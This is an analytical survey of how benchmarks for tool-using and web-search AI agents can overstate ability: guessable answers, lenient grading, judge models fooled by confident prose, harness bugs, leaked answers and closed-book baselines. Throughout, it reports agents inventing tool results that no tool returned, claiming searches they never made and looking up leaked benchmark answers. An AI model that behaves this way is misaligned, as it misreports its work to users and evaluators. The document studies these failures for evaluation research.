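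An agent can score well by guessing, without knowing the subject, if there are only a few answers to choose from. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) wrote a rubric for this problem in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* and had people and language models apply it to traces.

| Score | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence | The form of the task or answer makes a lucky guess extremely unlikely or impossible, as with working code or a long decimal |
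| 1 | Potential | Guessing could work in principle but isn't reasonable in practice |
| 2 | Clear | There are so few possible answers that random or partly informed guessing could pass a meaningful share of tasks |
| 3 | Impactful | The model clearly guesses or infers instead of doing the task, and this is enough to get the answer |

Levels 0 to 2 describe the task, while level 3 also depends on what the model did. An agent that explains its guess can get a 3, but will probably get a 2 if it makes the same guess silently. Mohl and colleagues noticed that combining task and behavior in one scale confused the language models they used as graders, which they call scanners, and they recommend narrower scanners.

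The rubric exposed a weakness in CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code of published papers and report the results. The grader requires an exact match, but the answer is often easy to guess because it is an axis label, the colour of a line or another item from a short list. Some models reported a p-value of "<0.05" without completing the task, because that is what papers usually report. In another case, a model that couldn't read a plot saw that the dataset covered only two countries and guessed Colombia.

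On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the scanners gave most questions a 2 or higher, which adds little to what we already know from the chance floor. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, nearly all the flags were mistakes. The exception was a task whose answer is a single digit, so a program that prints a fixed digit has a one in ten chance of passing, though the one agent that tried this failed.

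Scanners need human checking. On 256 traces, GPT-5.4 caught an estimated 93% of those that people scored 2 or 3 and wrongly flagged 14% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 44% and wrongly flagged 6%. The human graders could see the scanners' output, so the true agreement may be lower.

Generous marking has the same effect as a short list of answers. Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *AssistantBench*, collected 214 time-consuming web tasks, such as finding early-morning fitness classes near a given place. When the answer is a number, they give partial credit for being close:

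score = max(0, 1 − log₁₀(larger / smaller))

Here "larger" and "smaller" are the larger and smaller of the model's number and the correct one. An answer that is wrong by a factor of 2 scores 0.70, and one wrong by a factor of 3 scores 0.52. If a daycare centre charges $1,000 a month, a model that never looked at its website can answer $2,000 and earn 70% of the credit. Text answers also earn partial credit for words they share with the reference. Under these rules, the best model without web access averaged 22.2 out of 100 but matched the reference exactly on only 8.3% of tasks. Partial credit is reasonable when the aim is to rank systems that all score poorly, but it also means that much of a score can come from estimates any well-read person could make.

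### Graders that see only the prose

Many benchmarks use a language model as a judge, and a judge that sees only the final text can't tell whether a tool supplied its contents. Flynt (2026) gives an example in *GroundEval*, set in a simulated company. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running as an agent with search tools, had to determine whether an employee named Jamie was involved in creating a page on the company wiki on a certain date. It replied that there was no such page and that a colleague had created the relevant one. The page did exist, but the agent had never opened it.

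Two judge models, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, gave the reply 0.90 and 0.85. Kimi's output included praise for the agent's checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is wiki software). A program that compared the trace with a list of places the agent should have searched gave the search 0.273, and the answer scored 0.000.

An ordinary answer key would have caught the wrong answer, so Flynt goes too far in presenting this as a failure that final-answer scoring cannot detect. The judges, however, had neither the key nor the trace and could grade only how convincing the text was. They would have had no basis for giving a lower score to an agent that wrote the same reply without searching.

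A reference text doesn't help with grading if it doesn't contain the answer. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, re-scored traces of agents with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The stored references mostly described the task. For example, "Weather analysis for Mumbai" didn't give the correct temperature. A simple text-matching rule accepted an answer if it contained one of the first few longer words of the reference, so any made-up forecast that mentioned Mumbai would pass. Gurram also wrote a stricter validator, which checks that the agent made the right calls with the right arguments and that the values in its answer match what the tools return. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 94% of 306 traces. On those 306 traces, it scored 63.4% under the text-matching rule and 5.6% under the validator.

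Human annotators made the same mistake. Three of them graded a sample of traces using the same task descriptions and agreed closely, but their majority verdict differed from the validator's on 18 of 85 traces. Gurram checked those 18 against the correct tool output and found the validator right in 16 and the annotators right in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had executed no tool and had described a plausible result. Gurram both built the validator and settled the disagreements, so an independent check would be useful. However, most of the simulated tools (the calendar is an exception) always return the same output for the same request, which limits the room for judgement.

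### Tools that fail

An agent with no tools can look good because the agents with tools do badly. This happened on AssistantBench in 2024. The table gives the benchmark's results with GPT-4 Turbo, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Tasks answered | Average score when it answered | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with one worked example | 89.5% | 24.8 | 22.2 |
| Model alone, with instructions only | 53.6% | 30.7 | 16.5 |
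| Model with Google Search, with instructions only | 60.2% | 19.5 | 11.8 |
| SeeAct, an existing web agent | 15.5% | 26.3 | 4.1 |
| SPA, a web agent built for the benchmark | 35.9% | 30.9 | 11.1 |

The overall score is the share of tasks answered multiplied by the average score on those tasks. Yoran and colleagues stress that the models without web access invent facts and have low precision, which is the middle column of scores. But the web agents' precision was hardly better. They did worse overall mainly because they often gave up when they got lost on a website, and giving up scores zero. (The systems answered different sets of tasks, so the precision figures are not strictly comparable.)

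Yoran and colleagues then combined SPA with the model alone, which answered from memory whenever the agent gave up. This combination had the best overall score with GPT-4 Turbo, 25.2, but about 14 of those points came from answers written without the web. Someone who saw only the overall score would probably think it came from a good web agent.

These results are dated, and later agents use tools much better. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that use live services such as search engines, maps and code repositories. The best model passed 82.2% of the tasks, and only 36.7% of the failures across all models involved calling tools. Other common problems included misunderstanding the task, stopping too early and combining the results wrongly. In the underwriting benchmark, agents still made at least one faulty tool call in 32% of conversations.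 The number of errors had little to do with accuracy, but accuracy had a moderate to strong correlation with the share of errors that an agent followed with a successful call to the same tool.

Even so, a tool that works can lower a score. Flynt ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 96 questions about the simulated company, with and without tools. With tools, its score fell from 0.220 to 0.063 on questions about cause and effect, and from 0.487 to 0.359 on questions about whether some expected event had happened. It rose only on questions about what a given employee could have known, and barely, from 0.200 to 0.214. The average, weighted by the number of questions, fell from 0.32 to 0.23.

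Brief, unsuccessful searches probably explain the result on expected events. Flynt balanced those questions between events that happened and events that did not, so random guessing would get about half right. An agent that searches briefly, finds nothing and reports that nothing happened will be wrong whenever it has looked in the wrong place, as it did in the example with Jamie's wiki page. The sample is small and covers one model, but the result fits Jeong's earlier finding that GLM-5.1 scored higher on biomedical questions without tools.

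### Tool results that no tool returned

Some agents report tool results even though no tool ran. Gurram calls this fabricated tool use and measured it in 13 models, nearly all from 2025 or earlier. A trace counted if the agent had received no tool output but its answer still stated a result or an action that could only have come from a tool. The rate was 42.5% for Hermes 3 (an 8-billion-parameter open model), 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 18.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B. These rates are lower bounds because the rule rarely flagged a trace wrongly but missed about a third of the cases that a judge model found.

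These figures mostly reflect the design of the harness rather than dishonesty by the models. The harness required the model to write out a tool call as text, and later a line beginning "Final Answer:". Nothing made the model stop after the call, so many models wrote the call and the final answer in one reply, filling in the result they expected. The harness then accepted the final answer and ended the run without executing the call. This happened in 462 of the proprietary models' 469 traces without an executed tool call.

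So the model had issued a tool call, but the harness discarded it. The interface can greatly affect how often a model calls tools. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of traces in this harness and in 93.5% with its built-in function calling. Whether the tools are real matters less. In a pilot with four OpenAI models and a different set of tasks, the agents reported results without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

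Fabrication can also make an agent look robust. Gurram altered one argument in each agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester, and compared the results with normal runs of the same tasks. Across seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rose only from 94.9% to 95.4%. In 165 of the 175 runs meant to be altered, the model executed no tool, so there was no call to alter. In an earlier version of the analysis, Gurram had credited the model with rejecting 95% of the errors.

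An evaluator can detect this kind of fabrication by comparing the answer with the log of executed calls. The model's reply alone is not enough, because it may contain a well-formed call that never ran. Before blaming the model, the evaluator should also check whether the harness stops the model after each call and waits for the result.

### When making no call is the right choice

A run with no tool calls isn't necessarily bad, and ToolFailBench even penalises needless calls. How a benchmark should treat zero-call runs depends on what its tasks require.

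In MCP-Atlas, an agent that answers correctly from memory passes even if it never calls a tool. Bandi and colleagues decide whether a run passes by comparing its final answer with a list of facts that a correct answer should contain, regardless of how the agent got there. Partly covered facts earn half credit, and the answer passes if it earns at least 75% of the total. A further step assigns a cause only to runs that fail, and "no tool use" is one of eleven possible causes, so the label is not a penalty.

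Some models make no tool calls in many of their failed runs. Such runs account for 10.5% of failures overall, 25.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 40.1% for o3 Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model. Since o3 Pro passed only 44.5% of the 1,000 tasks, it failed roughly 220 of them without calling a tool. Bandi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model's default habits and tasks that need outside evidence. The share of failures without a tool call was 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, which came second overall, and 1.1% for Gemini 3 Flash.

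Other benchmarks fail a zero-call run even if the answer is right, sometimes with good reason. Gurram's validator requires the correct calls. The simulated weather tool draws its temperatures from a random number generator, so an agent can give the correct temperature without a call only by luck. If the task is to book an appointment, an agent that makes no call hasn't booked anything. Flynt's questions about whether something happened at the company are a less obvious case. An agent can guess "no" and be right, but a manager who asks whether anyone wrote a report on an incident wants somebody to have looked. Flynt therefore gives the answer 30% of the weight on these questions and the search 70%.

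For an ordinary factual question, requiring a tool call would penalize a model for answering correctly from memory. MCP-Atlas avoids that by grading only the answer, but as a result its failure statistics leave out zero-call runs that passed. The 10.5% is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents skipped their tools or how many passing answers came from memory.

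## How much of a web search agent's score is available before it searches?

Several groups have measured how many web search questions models can answer from memory, mostly on BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The question writers started with an answer and described it through clues that are vague on their own. One question asks for a learning institution that, among other things, held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. According to *FALCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, solving such a question often means rewording queries many times, combining evidence from several pages and ruling out candidates that fit only some of the clues.

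Such clues concern fixed historical facts, so a model that knows enough could answer without searching. In *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues tested how often models can do this on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, the expert-written academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and GAIA, whose tasks mix browsing with calculation and file handling.

### Scores without tools

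In the closed-book arm, Fan and colleagues removed all tools and told the models to commit to a best guess. Each model had four attempts per question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@4. Across 24 pairs of model and benchmark, the models solved 38.9% of questions on average. Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, with the highest from Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp-ZH.

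Fan and colleagues then calculated the lift, which is how many points search added to pass@4. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of questions without tools and gained 28.5 points from search, for a total of 73.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 20.4% without tools but gained 49.4 points, for a total of 69.8. Ranking the two by lift instead of total score would put DeepSeek well ahead. On HLE, search added only 5.8 points for MiniMax, 8.0 for Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6, but many HLE questions test reasoning more than search.

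The contrast between MiniMax and DeepSeek is probably exaggerated. Fan and colleagues switched off DeepSeek's reasoning in the closed-book arm, but let the Kimi and GLM models reason at length and did not control MiniMax's reasoning. If DeepSeek could reason when it had tools, some of its 49.4 points came from reasoning. The totals also depend on the measure. Averaged over the four attempts, MiniMax scored 60.4 with search and DeepSeek 61.4.

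Pass@4 also inflates the closed-book scores, because a question counts as correct if any of the four attempts is right, even by luck. With a single closed-book attempt, MiniMax would score below 44.5%.

MiniMax is also an outlier. The five other models that Fan and colleagues tested solved between 19.7% and 25.5% of a BrowseComp subset without tools. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp in a single turn without retrieval, while open models built on the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. A table in R&D World (2026) puts GPT-5.5 at 84.4% with tools, so search adds roughly 56 points, although the two figures come from different set-ups. So for most of these models, BrowseComp scores still depend mainly on search.

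### Knowing the facts or remembering the question

A model may answer a question correctly without searching because it has memorised the question, knows the underlying facts, or can infer the answer from the clues. In *CMASS* (2026), a set of search tests that includes revised versions of older questions, OpenAI's Sol model scored 89.7% on HotpotQA without searching and 94.6% with retrieval. On every dataset, its accuracy without searching was higher than the share of questions that had stayed unchanged, so it must have answered some of the revised questions correctly. Memorising the original questions can't explain those answers, though it may explain many of the others.

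The distinction affects what the closed-book score predicts. A model that knows a lot of geography will be useful on other geography questions, but having seen the answer key won't help a model elsewhere. The distinction doesn't affect the lift, since an evaluator subtracts the closed-book score either way.

Models are less likely to have seen the questions in a newly built benchmark. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Simple QA to Deep Research*, had GPT-5.5 turn simple factual questions into 500 research tasks by repeatedly exploring the web and adding what it found. The answer to each task is a report, which a judge model scores against an average of about 105 checkpoints, some on facts from outside sources and others on analysis. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on three wordings of each task. Removing the tools lowered scores by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

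Wang and colleagues' results give an average score of about 0.59 with tools and 0.45 without, so the models kept roughly three quarters of their score when they couldn't look anything up. The proportion is about the same for the factual checkpoints alone. Partial credit helps explain this, because a general report by a well-informed writer will satisfy many checkpoints. Wang and colleagues, however, call the drops in score large and conclude that the tasks contain obscure information that models rarely store.

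The rankings with and without tools also differ here. On the most detailed wording, Gemini 3.5 Flash came sixth with tools, at 0.74, but second without them, at 0.67. Tools raised its score by 0.07, compared with 0.23 for Qwen3.7-Max.

MiniMax M2.5 scored 0.46 without tools on that wording, while the six strongest models scored between 0.60 and 0.68. If its high closed-book score on BrowseComp came from unusually broad knowledge, it should have done better here. It may instead have been trained on BrowseComp questions or material derived from them. The comparison can't settle which explanation is right, because BrowseComp asks for a short answer and the other benchmark asks for a report.

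### Searching or checking a guess

A closed-book score shows what a model can answer without searching, but not how it uses its knowledge when it searches. To study this in a controlled environment, Fan and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues argue in *BrowseComp-Plus* that it is impossible to isolate the effect of retrieval without such a collection.

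Fan and colleagues traced where the key information in each query first appeared. Suppose an agent searches for "Ashgrove College graduation 2003". The query is retrieval-originated if the name Ashgrove first appeared on a page the agent had retrieved, and model-originated if it first appeared in the model's own reasoning. For every model, more than half of the queries were model-originated. That share rose as the search went on, reaching 70% to 80% by the end, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*.

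A model-originated query isn't necessarily a guess at the final answer. BrowseComp's clues are deliberately vague, so anyone answering its questions has to think of candidates and test them. For example, an agent that thinks of six colleges and rejects five is doing what the benchmark requires.

The agents also solved a distinct cluster of BrowseComp questions within very few search turns, which Fan and colleagues interpret as quick confirmation of an answer the model already suspected. BrowseComp's answers have also leaked onto the web, which may explain some of the short searches. Pang and colleagues found that an open agent called Agents-A1 tried to access benchmark-related material in 11.2% of its runs and got 91.6% of those right. After they blocked the leaks, its accuracy on those questions fell to 46.5%, and its overall score fell from 63.4% to 58.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall score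 fell by only half a point. A leaked answer inflates the lift, since a closed-book model can't look it up. But an agent that finds a leak doesn't always need it, since Claude Opus 4.6 still got eight of 11 suspect BrowseComp questions right after Anthropic removed the leaks behind its answers.

Fan and colleagues also removed every document that supported the right answer from the search collection, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Pass@4 averaged 6.2% across six models when they searched this altered collection, compared with 26.1% when the same models had no tools. Fan and colleagues conclude that the agents use search mainly to confirm what they already believe, and argue that a robust agent would have kept a plausible answer when it found no support.

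However, the closed-book prompt told the model to make its "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default search prompt told it to cross-check sources and "avoid unsupported speculation". An agent following the search prompt would have had good reason to discard a guess it couldn't support. Some of the drop therefore reflects a different willingness to guess, and some probably reflects misleading documents that led agents to wrong answers.

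*DeepStress* had earlier found that agents given only false documents still answered many HotpotQA questions but scored almost zero on BrowseComp-Plus. The low score doesn't show that models can't answer BrowseComp-Plus from memory. The models that Fan and colleagues tested could answer a fifth or more of it closed-book, but scored below 10% when search returned nothing useful. Bad search results can suppress a correct guess, so an evaluator can't replace the closed-book arm with a test that corrupts the results.

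Checking a guess can be good research if the check could have failed. If an agent suspects a certain college and then confirms the event in 2002, the ceremony in 2003 and every other clue, the answer is well supported, because a wrong guess would probably have failed on at least one clue. If the agent only confirms that the college exists, almost any guess would have passed. In the removal test, agents gave up many answers that they could have produced without searching, which suggests that their checks could fail. Whether agents use the evidence when it is available is a separate question.

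The better objection to guess-and-check searching is that it works only when the model can guess well, so it helps little with private or very recent facts.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Search*, tried to separate searching from using what an agent already knows. Their benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 questions that contain no descriptive clues, such as "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" They removed the direct link between the Wikipedia pages of Kane and his father, Graham, and found the shortest remaining route, which goes through Kane's brother and then the brother's stepmother, who is Graham's wife. They also masked names so that an agent can discover each person only by opening the previous page on the route.

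If an agent skips a page, Song and colleagues ask the model for the missing fact separately. They count the agent as having enough knowledge if its pages and recalled facts cover the whole route, or if a judge model can answer from the visited pages alone. They then combine three measures:

generation score = knowledge score × (F1 for using knowledge + F1 for refusing) / 2

The knowledge score is the share of questions on which the agent had enough knowledge. The F1 for using knowledge falls when the agent fails to answer when it should or answers when it shouldn't, and the F1 for refusing works the same way. An agent with a knowledge score of 0.8, an F1 of 0.6 for using knowledge and an F1 of 0.1 for refusing would score 0.28. The 25 models tested often failed to use sufficient evidence and hardly ever refused when evidence was lacking.

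The knowledge score helps diagnose why an agent failed, but it doesn't measure lift, because it deliberately accepts recalled facts alongside retrieved ones. Song and colleagues removed questions that could be answered from memory, but they tested this with only one model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. Graham Cornes is a former footballer and radio presenter, so a newer model may well name him without opening any page.

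### Questions about the last 90 days

To reduce the role of memory, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions, called LiveBrowseComp, that depend on facts published in the 90 days before they built the set. They started from databases of news, films, video games, security flaws, sports and earthquakes, and discarded prominent events and any facts that might still change. One question asks for the title of an eight-minute film from March 2026, which it describes by its theme, its two production companies and the artist who directed and starred in it.

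Annotators wrote the questions, and other people checked them. They removed any question that had a second valid answer, that one of three testers solved within 30 minutes, or that a searcher could answer from older pages alone. The answer need not be recent. In one question, a security flaw disclosed in 2026 leads to an older flaw, and the answer is the year 2020.

Every model scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp without tools. Using recent questions probably wouldn't have kept scores this low by itself, since the models that Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested did well on the recent news questions they chose to answer. Those questions were multiple-choice, while LiveBrowseComp asks about obscure facts and offers no options.

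With search, the 11 models averaged 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The cluster of very short searches largely disappeared, and most searches took more turns. The table shows the six models from the test with altered documents. The closed-book column gives pass@4 on BrowseComp-Plus, and the search columns give averages over four attempts.

| Model | Closed-book | BrowseComp with search | LiveBrowseComp with search | Drop |
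|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |

Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of prior knowledge. They had people try both sets, and the solve rates were nearly identical, at 30% on BrowseComp and 31% on LiveBrowseComp. But GLM 5.1 could answer at most about 23% of the questions from memory, and its score fell by 34 points, so lost guesses can't explain the whole drop. Partial knowledge may account for the rest, because a model that can't name the answer may still know which league or decade to search, and a closed-book test doesn't measure that.

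Results from small models make this explanation less convincing. Glasseeker-9B, an agent that Pang and colleagues trained, scored 61.6% on BrowseComp but 30 points lower, 31.3%, on LiveBrowseComp. It probably had very few correct guesses to lose, since larger open models from the same family answered only 1.5% of BrowseComp from memory. The drop could also occur because agents train on questions that resemble BrowseComp's, or because the search service covers obscure new pages poorly, and human solve rates can't rule out either possibility.

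The change in rankings is also weaker evidence than it seems. Fan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH but only 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. Much of the difference comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last of the 11 models on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Without it, the correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.92.

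### How fresh questions go stale

The facts in LiveBrowseComp were new in spring 2026, but later models may have learned them in training. Its questions and answers are also public, so agents may find them online. Even the same model can get different scores. Pang and colleagues measured 48.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on LiveBrowseComp, almost ten points more than Fan and colleagues had. The most likely reason is that they used a different harness, but the web may also have gained pages that make the answers easier to find.

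One remedy is to keep replacing the questions, but this is expensive for LiveBrowseComp because several people write and check each one. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) automates the work with three cooperating agents, which lets its builders replace overexposed questions with new ones based on recent information. Models scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them. If an agent scored 45% and the same model could guess 10%, more than a fifth of the agent's score would still be available without search.

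Developers could help by publishing closed-book scores with their results. The table in R&D World gives HLE scores with and without tools (64.5% and 59.0% for Claude Mythos 5, for example), but it gives BrowseComp scores only with tools. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a BrowseComp score of 92.1% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, taken from the developer's launch table. That score alone doesn't show how much the model could have answered without searching.

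Sun and Peng (2026), in *MagTrace*, studied a narrower task. They built an agent that searches the scientific literature to find how the magnetic moments in a material are arranged, and tested it on 18 materials with a score from 0 to 1 that also rewards sound citations. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.548 from memory, 0.676 when given the abstracts from one fixed search, and 0.839 as a full agent. The single search provided less than half of the gain over memory, and further searching and reading provided the rest.

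## What counts as a valid, non-empty tool interaction?

A tool call passes through the harness, the tool and whatever the tool reaches, and it can fail at any of these points. An evaluator therefore has to decide how far a call must get to count as valid. The table lists six stages in order. A filter set at a given stage keeps the runs in which at least one call got that far.

| Stage | A call reaches it if | Runs that a filter set here wrongly drops | Runs that it still lets through |
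|---|---|---|---|
| Emitted | The model wrote something meant as a call | None that attempted a call | Runs whose calls the harness never read |
| Parsed | The harness recognised the tool and its arguments | Runs whose calls the harness misread | Runs in which no tool ever ran |
| Executed | The tool ran | Runs that an outage cut short | Runs with nothing but errors |
| No error | Neither the status nor the text of the reply reports a failure | Runs in which an error was informative | Runs with nothing but empty replies |
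| Content | The reply contains something besides its wrapper | Runs in which "nothing found" was the right finding | Runs with irrelevant, repeated or false content |
| New and relevant | The content adds something that bears on the question | Runs that reached the answer by a route nobody foresaw | Runs in which the model already knew the answer |

The usual definition of a valid interaction (well formed, executed, non-empty and free of errors) sets the bar at "content". As an algorithm over traces, the filter looks like this:

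```
for each run:
    best = "no call"
    for each call the model wrote, in order:
        if the harness could not read it:      stage = "emitted"
        else if no tool ran:                   stage = "parsed"
        else if status or text shows an error: stage = "executed"
        else if the reply is an empty wrapper: stage = "no error"
        else if it adds nothing relevant:      stage = "content"
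        else:                                  stage = "new and relevant"
        best = whichever of best and stage is further along
    store best and the number of calls at each stage
keep the runs whose best is at or past the threshold
```

The inner loop has to go through the model's raw output, because a call that the harness failed to parse won't appear in the harness's list of calls. Storing the stage instead of a yes or no lets the evaluator repeat the analysis at another threshold, which is worth doing because the choice of runs can change the apparent link between interaction and answer quality.

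Many papers report a rate per call instead of filtering runs. To compare models, protocols and agent frameworks on web tasks, de Santana and Cortiz (2026), in *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack*, define a tool use success rate:

TUSR = (1 / |U|) × Σ tsi(u), summed over every call u in U

U is the set of all calls the agents made across the test set. The indicator tsi(u) is 1 if the tool is one of those offered and the execution succeeds, and 0 otherwise, so a call to an invented tool counts as a failure. A call that executes successfully counts as a success even if the reply is empty.

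TUSR is a rate per call, and it can differ greatly from the share of runs that contain a successful call. Suppose an agent makes no calls on 99 questions and 20 successful calls on the hundredth. Its TUSR is 100%, but only 1% of its runs contain a successful call. If another agent makes four failed calls and then a successful one on every question, its TUSR is only 20%, although every run contains a successful call. TUSR is undefined for an agent that never calls a tool, because the formula divides zero by zero.

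Both kinds of failure appear in *You Know What I Mean* (Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg, 2026), where agents have to work out which item on GitHub, a code-sharing site, a developer's chat message refers to. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite made no call in 65.5% of the 400 examples, and a rate calculated per call would leave out all of those examples. Llama-3.3-70B made about three calls per example but had a tool-error rate of 72.9%. Gemini found the right item in 4.0% of examples and Llama in 1.5%.

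### Calls that never run

Dobriy, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic SPARQL*, tested agents that answer questions by writing queries in SPARQL, a language for databases that store facts as a graph. Of 38,886 queries, 29,431 (75.7%) executed, but the rate differed widely between the two models tested. GPT-5.2's queries executed 97.4% to 98.0% of the time, depending on the set-up, and Qwen3-8B's 41.5% to 61.1%. (The paper's discussion calls the Qwen figures error rates, but its results and conclusion show that they are success rates.) Qwen's most common problems were queries that did not parse and faulty prefixes, the abbreviations that SPARQL uses for long identifiers.

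GPT-5.2 still answered only 42.1% to 45.4% of the questions correctly, so a query can execute without producing a correct answer. A query can also look plausible but get essential details wrong. When Dobriy and colleagues asked a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for a query about Tim Berners-Lee's publications, it wrote one with the wrong server address and the wrong database field names.

Some faults can't be detected from the call alone. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, which they have to find through a search function before using them. Its invalid tool call rate is the fraction of calls that break a structural or procedural rule. A call is invalid if the agent has not yet retrieved the tool, the arguments don't match, or the agent supplies an input it has not yet obtained. The last condition would catch an agent that makes up an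 order number in the right format.

The rate of invalid calls ranged from 0.68% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, which solved 77.06% of the tasks, to 51.71% for GPT-5.4-Mini, which solved 3.07%. But Qwen3-14B solved only 0.92% of the tasks with an invalid-call rate of just 3.94%, so most of its calls were valid but did not lead to an answer.

When a call fails to parse, the harness may be at fault. If the harness accepts only double quotation marks around arguments and a model writes single ones, the harness will record no calls, and a model that tried to search on every question will look like one that never searches. Gurram's comparison of two interfaces for the same Qwen model, described earlier, showed how large such effects can be.

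The opposite case, where the model departs from the format, looks the same in the harness's log. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions by searching a graph database. In one training run, the model began to write its searches inside its reasoning section, and soon afterwards the harness stopped parsing them. In another run, none of the model's 3,531 test outputs had the required format, so its strict accuracy was zero, although 36.45% of them contained the correct answer.

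An evaluator can tell these cases from real zero-call runs by searching the raw output for tool names and comparing the count with the number of parsed calls. If the two differ, the evaluator can run some of the unparsed calls by hand. If those calls work, the remedy is to repair the harness and repeat the test, because dropping the affected runs would base the model's score on whichever calls happened to be parsed.

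### Errors that look like successes, and errors that help

A success code is not enough to show that a call worked. *MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested models on live services such as maps, search engines and payment systems. Sometimes a service returned 200, the web's code for success, with an error message in the reply. In one example, a map service could not turn an address into coordinates, but its reply would still pass a filter that checks only for a success code and a non-empty body.

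The benchmark uses a language model to judge whether each reply succeeded. Checking the fields in which a service reports failures takes less computation and could come first. Searching the text for the word "error" is riskier, because it would also reject a valid manual page about error codes.

A well-written call may not return a useful result. On browser tasks, Qwen3-coder scored 88.7% for choosing the right tool and arguments, but only 29.3% once the calls were run and their results checked. On search tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were almost equal at writing calls (73.2% and 72.8%) but far apart on results (36.8% and 62.0%). Fan, Ding and colleagues explain that Claude more often chose Google's search tool, which failed less often than its competitors. These are 2025 models, but the validity rate of any model that chooses between services will partly measure how reliable those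 services are.

Some false replies would pass any check for errors or emptiness. Liu and colleagues replaced useful tools with broken ones, including a refund tool that returned the status "tuna". Silent failures like this lowered accuracy more than explicit error messages or tools with misleadingly similar functions. Agents also tried to use values from unreliable replies somewhat more often when failures were silent (11.99% of their calls) than when the tool reported an error (9.67%). An evaluator with a list of permitted refund statuses can catch "tuna" automatically, but would have to check the underlying records to catch a wrong status that looked plausible.

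An accurate error message can be useful. One message in the *MCPToolBench++* logs identifies "url" as a required property, which gives an agent enough information to correct the call. In the insurance benchmark, recovering from errors mattered more than avoiding them. An error can also answer the user's question, as when the user asks whether a configuration file exists and the tool returns "no such file or directory".

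A sensible filter doesn't count errors as valid interactions, but it still lets a run qualify if a later interaction succeeds. Before runs with only errors are discarded, someone should read a sample of them.

### When nothing is the right result

In *SAGA*, Zhang and Tsuda (2026) measure the empty-result rate, the proportion of generated queries that return no answer. They compare their system, SAGA, with an earlier agent called SPINACH, using the same language model for both. The systems differ mainly in their interfaces. Wikidata, the database behind most of the tests, often specifies what kind of thing a property applies to. For example, "genre" applies to a novel but not a person. SAGA removes properties that conflict with the item's type before the model chooses one, so the model writes fewer queries that can't match anything.

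| Test set | Empty results, SPINACH | Empty results, SAGA | F1, SPINACH | F1, SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-7 | 22.2% | 15.6% | 44.6 | 64.9 |
| QALD-9-plus | 38.6% | 25.8% | 43.5 | 55.7 |
| QALD-10 | 32.4% | 21.9% | 41.6 | 53.0 |
| WikiWebQuestions | 75.5% | 27.0% | 34.4 | 51.5 |
| SPINACH test set | 52.4% | 49.3% | 17.0 | 20.6 |

F1 measures the overlap between the returned answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose on every set, but not in proportion to the fall in empty results. The empty-result rate fell by 48.5 points on WikiWebQuestions, where F1 rose by 17, but by only 6.6 points on QALD-7, where F1 rose by 20. A non-empty reply can still come from the wrong property, since SAGA's filter sometimes hides the right one. On the four sets where Zhang and Tsuda checked this, the filter kept only 62.1% of the properties in the reference queries.

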